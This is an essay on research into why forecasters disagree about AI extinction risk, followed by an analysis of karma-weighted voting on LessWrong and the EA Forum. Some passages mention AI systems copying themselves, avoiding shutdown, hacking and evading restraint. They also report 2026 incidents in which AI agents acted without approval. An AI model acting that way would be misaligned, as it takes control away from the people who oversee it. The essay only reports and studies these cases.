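Robert Aumann proved that people who meet certain conditions cannot keep disagreeing. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, rational Bayesian agents with identical priors must have identical posteriors if they have common knowledge of each other's posteriors and rationality. A *Bayesian* agent assigns probabilities to claims and revises them by the rules of probability when it learns something new. The *prior* is the probability before the evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability after it. Posteriors are *common knowledge* when each agent knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

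Such agents do not need to show each other their evidence, because a stated probability is evidence. Suppose two of them begin with the same prior, and one now says 25 per cent while the other says 1. The second can infer that the first has seen something alarming, and the first that the second has seen something reassuring. Both revise their figures, and each learns from how far the other moved, until the figures match.

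People who argue about AI meet few of these conditions. The paper on the unilateralist's curse calls the assumption of identical priors problematic even for disagreements in general. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a worried researcher puts it at 25 per cent. Both see the same event and agree that it is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The sceptic should then move to about 1 per cent and the worried researcher to about 77 per cent. The gap between them roughly triples even though both have updated correctly.

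It is also hard for people to make their honest posteriors common knowledge. They use p(doom) to refer to different events, and some, like Carlsmith, have no settled figure for others to know. Agreement further requires each side to believe that the other reasons well. Someone who thinks the other camp has talked itself into its opinion has no reason to move towards that opinion.

### The 2022 tournament

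The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, describes a four-stage process of deliberation. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

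The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Specialists were more pessimistic about the other threats too, but the gap was much wider for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before and could not absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to argue his own side because, after so much time on LessWrong, he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could think recent advances in AI were hype.

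### Eight weeks of structured argument

The institute designed its next study partly to test these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposing sides work together to find what divides them. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. In the tournament, all had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. The other eleven, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call the concerned group, were safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. The institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent.

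Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy below 1 trillion dollars a year. This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's, which would probably also cover AI systems taking all power from humanity but leaving billions of people alive and prosperous. One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the study because they had come to think a takeover was more likely than extinction or collapse.

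The two groups debated on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. Each pair had to summarise each other's views, then suggest events that might change their minds.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
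|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they moved towards the other side. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. Three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had responded to the recent release of GPT-4 with more willingness to regulate AI than they had expected. One of them went from 60 to 30 per cent partly for this reason. Much of the small convergence therefore came from the news, and might have happened if the two groups had never met.

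Adversarial collaborations in other fields seldom convert participants either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in one said their beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some in the last group said their joint studies had shown when each side's intuition held. The participants in the AI study could not test their views on the end of the world this way.

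### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement and found moderate evidence against one of them, that people had not engaged enough or had misunderstood each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, each participant named the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists were similar. For low risk, both groups listed the arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. For high risk, both listed fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and companies' incentives to be careless.

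The sceptics' account of the concerned group's arguments had at least one important omission. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum pointed out, it left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares had also made this argument against Carlsmith. It reverses the burden of proof, so a sceptic who missed it could know every other argument and still not see why the concerned group found a high estimate natural. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant making this argument in the survey, under the alias Yael, so the rest of the concerned group may not have relied on it.

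The sceptics also got more help in understanding the other side than their opponents did. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British research agency. The study is therefore better evidence that more exposure to the other side's case does not convert sceptics than that it does not convert their opponents. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that being able to summarise an argument may fall short of a deeper understanding, which takes longer to reach.

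### How to score a crux

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should be able to name events that would bring their views closer. The groups and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

In ordinary speech, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues also take into account how likely each answer is. An alien invasion might change everyone's view of the future, but it would be a poor crux because nobody expects one. They use two scores:

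- **Value of information** measures how much one person expects to change their estimate on learning the answer, counting both possible answers in proportion to their likelihood.
- **Value of discrimination** measures how much closer together two people should expect to be once they both know the answer. It is negative if they should expect to be further apart.

The crux that scored best for bringing the groups together concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the answers of Yael and a sceptic called Blake, whose score as a pair on this question was the median of all 121 possible pairs.

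| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To calculate the expected gap, the researchers need a single probability that testers will find the abilities. They convert each person's probability into odds, 0.176 for Blake and 0.460 for Yael. They then take the square root of the product, which is 0.285, and convert it back into a probability of 22.2 per cent. The gap would be 30.3 points if testers find the abilities and 19.2 points if they don't, so the expected gap is 22.2 per cent of 30.3 plus 77.8 per cent of 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than the present gap.

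Rosenberg and colleagues give the expected gap as 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35 per cent, whereas this calculation gives a reduction of about 4.5 per cent. The results differ because their score uses a logarithmic scale, on which a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent can count for more than a move from 15 to 18 per cent. They seem to have reduced the original gap by the resulting percentage. With either method, the best question they found leaves about 95 per cent of the disagreement.

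### Why the best crux does so little

The explanation is mostly in the table. Blake's estimate hardly depends on the answer, so nearly all of the expected movement has to come from Yael. But she cannot expect to become less worried on average, because if she did, she should lower her estimate today. Using her 31.5 per cent probability that the abilities will appear, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. It shrinks, to 20.9 points, only if we use Blake's lower probability of 15 per cent. A crux can therefore be expected to bring this pair together only to the extent that they disagree about how likely the abilities are to appear, and their probabilities differ by a factor of two.

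The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently give more than a 10 per cent chance to later raising that estimate above 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent risk already amounts to 0.1 per cent. In addition, nothing that happens by 2030 can reveal very much about 2100, seventy years later.

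The figure of 5 per cent describes the median pair, and for one other pair the same question would remove 23 per cent of the disagreement. The researchers asked about each event separately. Several surprising events together might move people much further than any one of them, but the study did not measure their combined effect.

The next table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. Before learning any of these outcomes, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.1 per cent and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent.

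| Event by 2030 | Chance, according to sceptics | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Chance, according to concerned | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
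| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| At least two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, each group found the most informative to be whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would become much less worried if alignment researchers such as Christiano, Soares and Nanda became less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. One explained that those researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views might not be a reason for a sceptic to change too.

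The question about alignment researchers would therefore probably push the groups apart. The researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and if they don't, a concerned participant called Riley would go from 30 to 33.8 per cent. Claire, from the other group, would stay at one in a billion either way. Rosenberg and colleagues think people follow their peers mainly because they trust them to notice important information, and less because they want to fit in, but their study could not separate the two reasons. Under either explanation, each group treats the other's opinions as weak evidence or none, so an essential part of Aumann's argument fails.

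Some popular topics of debate turned out to be poor cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate of extinction risk at all if American economic growth averaged 4 per cent a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deployment. Two people could therefore settle whether AI is good for the economy without getting any closer to agreement about extinction.

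### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups disagreed less in a survey, suggested by one participant, that covered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
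| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No such outcome by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues see substantial evidence that the disagreement is partly about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields (the median probability was 90 per cent among sceptics and 88 per cent among concerned participants). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

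The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. They thought that some important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would learn physical skills more slowly than intellectual ones. They also saw a 20 per cent chance, compared with the concerned group's 4 per cent, that people would develop powerful AI and then choose not to use it widely, for reasons such as cost or a coordinated decision.

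The similar totals for the thousand years make the groups look closer than they are. The median concerned participant gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.02 per cent. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4 per cent against 2, that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being. Someone who fears widespread misery and someone who fears extinction can give the same total but want governments to prepare for different things.

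If the dispute is largely about timing, there is little reason to expect events in this decade to end it. A sceptic who expects serious trouble after 2200 can accept that AI is progressing steadily without becoming more worried about this century.

### Long chains of argument

The last explanation was that the two groups view the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to species that encountered a more intelligent one, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated.

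Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what this difference means. One thought it was too early to call it a difference in worldview. If worried researchers trust long arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The study covered only AI, so it cannot show whether they trust long arguments on other subjects. Another reader offered a more charitable explanation. Nobody has ever built a machine that could wipe out humanity, so sceptics can point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would happen. On this view, worried researchers make long arguments because their position requires them, whatever kind of argument they prefer.

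A third reader accepted this explanation but did not think it helped the concerned group. The reader wrote that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that cannot persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction is probably not strong enough to be an exception. The reader also thought worried researchers had more reason to deceive themselves, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 per cent. Yael would reply that humanity's survival is what requires the long chain of events.

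The way the institute chose the participants also makes the result hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group; other referrals came from the wider effective altruism community. These people may have shared friends, employers and reading as well as a view of AI. Their median of 20 per cent is therefore weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe, and a different set of worried researchers might have argued differently or been easier to persuade. The sceptics were also unusual, because they had already gone through months of discussion in the tournament, and anyone persuaded there to give an estimate above 1 per cent was ineligible. A study of people with less settled views might have found more movement.

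### What the first results did to the forecasts

By mid-2025, some of the tournament's short-term predictions could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so.

| Outcome | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by specialists |
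|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win gold in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. Specialists had given the actual outcome nearly four times the probability that superforecasters had, so on this result alone, someone who had trusted both groups equally about the pace of AI should now favour the specialists by nearly four to one. That is a substantial shift in whom to trust about the pace of AI, but not about its danger.

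The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate across the 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. The specialists were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was 3.50 dollars a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' 4.50 and an actual cost of 7.50. On these questions specialists tended to expect faster change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

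The typical forecaster in either group did worse than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly or events that were unlikely. The results therefore give some support to the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, even though it worked poorly for AI.

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk. The results weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters about AI on the basis of their record, which was poor on AI and no better overall than the specialists'. But they do not show that the specialists are right about extinction. Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked yet, and accuracy over three years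 may be a poor guide to them.

Faster progress could also leave the sceptics' estimates largely unchanged, for reasons they had given in advance. In the 2023 study, the researchers asked participants how they would rate the risk if AI had, or had not, solved novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic would put it at 0.12 per cent if AI had and 0.10 per cent if it had not. The concerned group's median answers were 20 per cent and 23.75 per cent, so success would if anything make this group slightly less worried. The Olympiad medal, which Yudkowsky and Christiano had recorded forecasts of, also settles little between them, because it reveals almost nothing about how far experiments on weak systems help with dangerous ones.

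### When the same event points both ways

People can agree that an event happened and still disagree about whether it is good or bad news, so even evidence about dangerous behaviour, which ought to matter more than evidence about mathematics, may not settle a dispute. In the clearest example from 2023, participants considered whether economic growth of more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070 would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Ten said more, eight said less and four saw no difference. One reason for alarm was that AI powerful enough to produce such growth would be dangerous, while one reason for reassurance was that people would have to be controlling it successfully to get so much useful work out of it. The concerned group was also divided, with six reassured and five alarmed.

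The concerned group split in a similar way over the question about METR's tests. One participant would have added ten percentage points to their estimate if testers found the three abilities, because dangerous systems would be arriving sooner. Another would have been somewhat less worried, because finding the abilities by 2030 would show that testers were doing their job well. A third thought a positive result would bring the danger closer but also make governments more likely to act, and could not say which effect was larger. A sceptic called James thought a positive result gave little reason for alarm. He pointed out that the abilities might be very weak, that the question did not require an AI to harm anyone, and that people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards.

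People can interpret the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted without approval, in all of these ways. Someone who reasons like James can treat them as failures that the companies found and can now fix. Someone who expects AI systems to seek power can treat them as early examples of what theory predicted. The companies' decision to disclose the incidents reassures people who feared that nobody would notice, but it does little to reassure those who think that more capable agents would have hidden what they were doing.

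The 2023 forecasts suggest that such an event might do little to bring the sides together. One question was whether, by 2030, developers would disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least 10 million dollars to build, after it had sought power on its own. Hacking and getting round its developers' attempts to restrain it both counted as seeking power. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic resemble this, though they would count only if the developers had disabled or destroyed the system in response. The median sceptic gave the event a 5 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 30 per cent, so it would have surprised the sceptics far more. Yet the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of catastrophe only to 0.2 per cent, while the median concerned participant would have raised theirs to 30 per cent. Both groups would have become more worried, and the gap between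 them would have grown from about 25 percentage points to about 30.

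## How forum votes decide what is read

Participants in the 2023 study had to engage with their opponents' arguments, but readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum don't have to. These forums rank posts largely by votes, so a reader may never see an argument that got few of them.

### From a vote to a place on the page

Both sites run on the same software, ForumMagnum, according to *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*. Readers can vote each post and comment up or down. LessWrong's team asks them to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. Each vote adds or removes points, and the total is the *karma* of the post or comment. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written.

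A vote's strength, the number of points it adds or removes, rises with the voter's karma. A click gives a normal vote, and holding the button down gives a strong one. The table shows some of the values listed in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*. EA Forum's *Vote strength* has the same list.

| Voter's karma | Points for a normal vote | Points for a strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
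| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The first 1,000 karma raises a user's strong vote from 1 point to 6, but the next 9,000 adds only 3 more. In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user was shocked that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders, a figure that compares the strongest possible vote with the weakest. Another user in the discussion pointed out that nobody on the EA Forum had even 25,000 karma at the time, so the strongest vote anyone there could cast was worth 9 points.

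A new post on LessWrong starts with a strong upvote from its author, and a new comment starts with a normal upvote. LessWrong set these defaults in 2018, according to *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018). A post by an author with 10,000 karma therefore starts with 9 points, compared with 2 for an author with 50 karma.

The software then combines a post's score with its age. For its list of latest posts, LessWrong says it uses the same formula as Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. According to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), that formula, before any penalties, is:

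rank = (points − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

Age has the larger exponent, so every post eventually sinks. LessWrong's developers may use different constants, but with those of Hacker News, a ten-hour-old post needs about 96 points to rank level with a four-hour-old post that has 21.

Early votes matter a great deal under such a formula. If a user with 1,000 karma strong-downvotes a four-hour-old post with 8 points, the post falls to 2 points and ranks as low as an 8-point post that is more than twelve hours old. The same vote would hardly affect a post with 200 points.

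Scores also affect the order of the comments under a post. One LessWrong user complained that most people read only the top few, so good early comments keep collecting votes and good late ones go unnoticed. If a comment's score falls far enough below zero, the software collapses it and readers have to click to read it.

Posts on the Alignment Forum appear automatically on LessWrong with two scores. Votes from people allowed to vote on the Alignment Forum change both scores, while votes from other LessWrong users change only the ordinary one. Moderators also affect what people read, for example by choosing about three posts a week to email to more than 30,000 subscribers.

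### When a few votes outweigh many

In *Poll*, Howard (2025) asked EA Forum users whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. His own normal votes were worth 2 points and his strong votes 6. A user with between 10 and 100 karma had normal votes worth 1 point and strong votes worth 2.

If ten such beginners upvote a comment and two people with Howard's karma strong-downvote it, the beginners add 10 points and the other two remove 12. Not counting the author's own vote, the comment ends at −2, although five out of six voters upvoted it.

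The result depends on the kind of vote as well as on karma. If the beginners had all cast strong votes, the comment would have ended on 8, and if the two established users had cast normal ones, it would have ended on 6. Jason, a user whose strong vote was worth 9 points, was more troubled by differences in how often people cast strong votes than by the scale itself. He pointed out that someone with 100 karma could have more influence than he did by using strong votes much more often. Michael Dickens said he never used them, except for the one the forum automatically gives his own posts.

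Jason gave two more examples of results he thought undesirable, which the table shows together with the one based on Howard's figures.

| Upvotes | Downvotes | Score | Number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten normal votes worth 1 | Two strong votes worth 6 | −2 | 10 for, 2 against |
| Nine normal votes worth 2 | Strong votes worth 9, 8 and 7 | −6 | 9 for, 3 against |
| Four strong votes worth 6 | Five strong votes worth 6 | −6 | 4 for, 5 against |

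As far as Jason could remember, a score of −6 was low enough to hide a comment. He compared hiding a comment to cutting off a parliamentary debate, which usually takes more than a simple majority. The nine people in his first example could have kept the comment visible by casting strong votes, but they had no way of knowing they were in the majority and about to lose.

Jason suggested that when the software determines whether to hide something, it should count at most a third of the votes on each side as strong. The three downvotes in his first example would then be worth 9, 2 and 2 points, and the comment would end at +5. He also wanted hiding to require more downvotes than upvotes, by a margin that depended on how many people had voted.

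### The charge of groupthink

Howard's main objection to the system is that it reinforces itself. Readers upvote posts they agree with, the writers gain karma, and their votes then count for more. Dissenters lose karma, and some stop writing.

Bob Jacobs, who had largely left the EA Forum, added that a downvote lowers both a comment's score and its author's future voting power. People who want their own side to stay in charge therefore have a reason to upvote allies and downvote opponents. He said that after he had argued against claims about inherited racial differences, some of his older posts lost points and his votes became weaker. The forum forbids mass downvoting, and its staff can look up who is responsible, but votes are otherwise private. Jacobs thought people could easily get away with a few hostile votes.

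Another user, Knight Lee, worked out how strong this feedback could become if vote strength rose in direct proportion to karma. He imagined 67 people in one faction and 33 in another, with everyone upvoting only their own side. The larger faction's comments would soon have four times as much karma as the smaller faction's, then eight times, then sixteen. Lee noted that the real scale is much flatter. For anyone with less than 25,000 karma, doubling it adds at most one point to a strong vote, and a normal vote never rises above 2 points. The feedback is therefore too weak to grow like this, but it still gives a lasting advantage to the people who arrived first and wrote the most.

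Czynski, in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, made a different objection to LessWrong's system in early 2021. Because everyone on the site knows that everyone else can see the scores, a high score makes it common knowledge that respected users approve of a post, whether or not they are right. Weighted votes extend these users' authority from what they write to whatever they upvote. A reader can hide the scores, but Czynski thought this hardly helped, because the reader would still assume that everyone else was looking at them. Czynski proposed remedies ranging from ranking posts by unweighted votes to abolishing votes on comments and showing them in random order.

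A member of LessWrong's team replied that most people on the internet should not have an equal vote on the site, and that those who had proven themselves should have more say. The team member listed writers who had started as newcomers, earned a reputation and then influenced the site's culture, including Kokotajlo, Hubinger and Turner, but conceded that weighted voting is a bet that the existing culture is healthy.

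LessWrong's developers also want to protect the site from sudden crowds. On most sites, a popular post attracts many first-time visitors, whose votes outweigh everyone else's. This is why the most popular posts in a specialised section of Reddit often have little to do with its subject. Weighting votes reduces such a crowd's effect on the scores. Jason made a similar point about the EA Forum, which drew a surge of attention in 2022 after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism.

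This is a good reason to give new accounts weak votes, but not to let someone with 10,000 karma outvote someone with 1,000. Several people who replied to Howard wanted a compromise along these lines. Dickens would have been happier if vote strength stopped rising at 1,000 karma, and Nick Laing thought a maximum of 4 or 5 points might be enough. In *Revisiting the karma system* in 2022, Stefan Schubert had instead argued for a bigger gap between strong and weak voters, because he found it more informative to know what the best-informed users thought. But he also complained that karma rewards people too much for how much they write.

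Karma's bias towards people who write a lot matters particularly for arguments about AI, because many of the people who know most about the subject do not write on these forums. A professor of machine learning who opened an account to dispute a post about extinction would start with votes worth 1 point, while a prolific commenter with no technical training could have votes worth 9.

A reader of Czynski's post argued that critics of weighting votes by karma would need to show that it buries valuable outside views, or that users with a lot of karma judge posts worse than users with little. If high-karma users judge better, the reader argued, weighting improves the ranking, and its reliance on status is not a sufficient objection. Another reader asked for examples of excellent posts by little-known users that had received strangely low scores, but Czynski gave none.

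Defenders of the voting system have also offered little evidence. Toby Tremlett, who works on the EA Forum, said he usually agreed with the negative scores he saw on posts, and that he rarely saw people use strong downvotes to suppress good contributions. Nanda guessed that the penalty for dissent was fairly minor and that the system's ability to pick out good posts outweighed it. Both were giving their impressions, and both have done well on the forum. Jacobs pointed out that people who dislike the system tend to leave, so discussions on the forum will underrepresent them.

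Some people who worked with or proposed weighted voting have had doubts about it. A LessWrong user who believed they were the first to suggest it there said they had come to agree that Czynski had found a big drawback, though perhaps not one big enough to outweigh the benefits. They were embarrassed not to have foreseen it, and said they would try having no votes at all if they were starting a new forum.

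Reddit, where everyone's vote is equal, has a section for effective altruism. Ebenezer Dukakis, who used both it and the EA Forum, thought the Reddit discussions were not very good, but he could not tell whether this was because votes were equal or because fewer committed people took part. He suggested that the EA Forum could run one section without votes as a control group.

### What agreement votes can separate

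The groupthink charge would be weaker if people did not downvote merely because they disagreed. In 2022 LessWrong's team added *agreement votes* to comments, which it still described that July as something of an experiment. A reader can now upvote a comment for being useful and separately record that they think it is wrong. The agreement vote does not change the comment's karma, so a well-argued comment that most readers reject can stay near the top, and its author can keep their vote strength.

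If a critic of AI safety research posts a comment that gets 25 karma and an agreement score of −12, a newcomer can see that readers found it worth reading but mostly disagreed with it. If the forum had only one kind of vote, those readers would have had to choose which opinion to express, and the score might have been near zero, like that of a comment nobody cared about.

The separation works only if voters want to keep the two judgements apart. Someone who wants fewer people to read an argument can give it a karma downvote. Under the EA Forum's voting norms, users should not strong-downvote a post because they disagree with it, or strong-upvote it because they agree and want others to see the opinion first. But the norms allow a normal upvote if "you just generally like it", and people tend to like what they agree with. Jacobs doubted that the norms would make much difference when the incentives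 work against them.

LessWrong introduced agreement votes for comments but not for the posts that start most discussions, and users have repeatedly asked for them there too. A long comment may also make several claims, and one agreement score cannot show which of them readers reject. Czynski's objection applies to agreement votes as well, perhaps more strongly than to karma, because the score shows every reader what the crowd believes, often before they have worked out what they think themselves.

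### Experiments with random votes

A comment might have a high score because it is good, or because its first few readers liked it and later ones followed them. To separate the two, researchers have added votes at random on other sites. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports the best-known such experiment, run on a site where users share and discuss news. Over five months, the researchers manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. They gave some comments an extra upvote as soon as they were posted, gave some a downvote, and left others alone for comparison.

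Comments got the extra vote at random, so those with and without it should have been equally good on average. Yet an upvote made later users 32 per cent more likely to rate a comment positively and raised its final rating by 25 per cent on average. Downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them. Taylor (2013), one of the researchers, described the result in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on the order in which the votes arrive.

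Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes a program picked a new post and a new comment, then upvoted each one, downvoted it or left it alone at random, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later they recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes.

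| Random vote | Effect on final score of posts | Effect on final score of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | 11% higher | No clear increase |
| Downvote | 5% lower | 37% lower |

On Reddit, the downvotes did lasting damage, especially to comments. One likely reason is that the two sites ordered comments differently. The site that Muchnik and colleagues used showed them in chronological order, so people kept seeing downvoted comments and could correct their scores. Reddit ranks comments by score and shows only the top 200 by default, so a downvoted comment may drop out of view before anyone corrects its score. Glenski and Weninger's averages are less certain than they look, because a few posts and comments on Reddit get enormous scores. Their clearest results appeared only after they removed the top 1 per cent.

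LessWrong and the EA Forum are more like Reddit in this respect, since they also rank comments by score and hide those with low scores. The exact percentages probably don't apply to them, though. A popular discussion on Reddit can have thousands of comments, while one on these forums may have a few dozen. An interested reader can get through that many, so it is easier for someone to find and upvote a comment that others have downvoted. But fewer voters are there to correct a mistake, and an early strong vote can be worth 6 or 9 points, whereas the experimenters' votes were worth 1. No one has measured which of these differences matters more.

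LessWrong users have known about this research for years. In *Meta*, one of them described the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues and warned that the site's karma would create the same bias. The user had once opposed all scoring of comments, but had mostly come to accept it after seeing how well people on LessWrong used it. Knowing about the bias may not protect people from it, though. Glenski and Weninger mention a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own, which seems inconsistent with the experimental results.

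Visible popularity has a similar effect outside online arguments. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some listeners chose without seeing others' choices. The rest were divided into separate "worlds" and could see how often each song had been downloaded in their own world. The researchers measured a song's quality by how well it did among the first group. *The difference between a herd and a crowd* recounts that the best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely became hits, but those in between could have almost any level of success.

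If the same is true of forum posts, a very high or very low score is informative, while the difference between 30 and 60 points may be mostly luck. But it is reasonable to define a song's quality as how many people like it when nobody influences them, and that definition doesn't work for arguments. Hiding the scores would make votes a better measure of what readers think, but an argument about AI can be popular with every independent reader and still be wrong.

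Removing social influence from the ranking also has a drawback. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg, who showed people posts in different orders. Random order produced the least biased ratings but made people look at a lot of dull material. Ranking by popularity gave inconsistent results, because small early differences grew. Czynski's proposal to show comments in random order would involve the same trade-off.

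These experiments show that early votes influence later ones, but they did not test whether votes work against dissent. The researchers chose comments at random, regardless of the opinions expressed, and every vote counted equally. Anyone who concludes from these results that voting causes groupthink must also assume that established users vote early, strongly, and against views they do not share.

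### Whether the forums vote down dissent about AI

Researchers could test these assumptions with the forums' own data, but no published analysis seems to have compared the scores of dissenting and orthodox posts about AI. Researchers do use the data for other purposes. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022), for example, draws on 25,841 LessWrong posts and 708,807 replies to study the kinds of argument people make.

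In *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, a user analysed about 5,000 EA Forum posts from the period up to March 2021 and gave each one a *controversy* score, using a formula from Reddit. The score is the total number of votes raised to a power, which is the number of votes on the losing side divided by the number on the winning side. A post with 50 upvotes and 10 downvotes has 60 votes and a power of 0.2, so it scores about 2.3. A post with 50 votes on each side scores 100.

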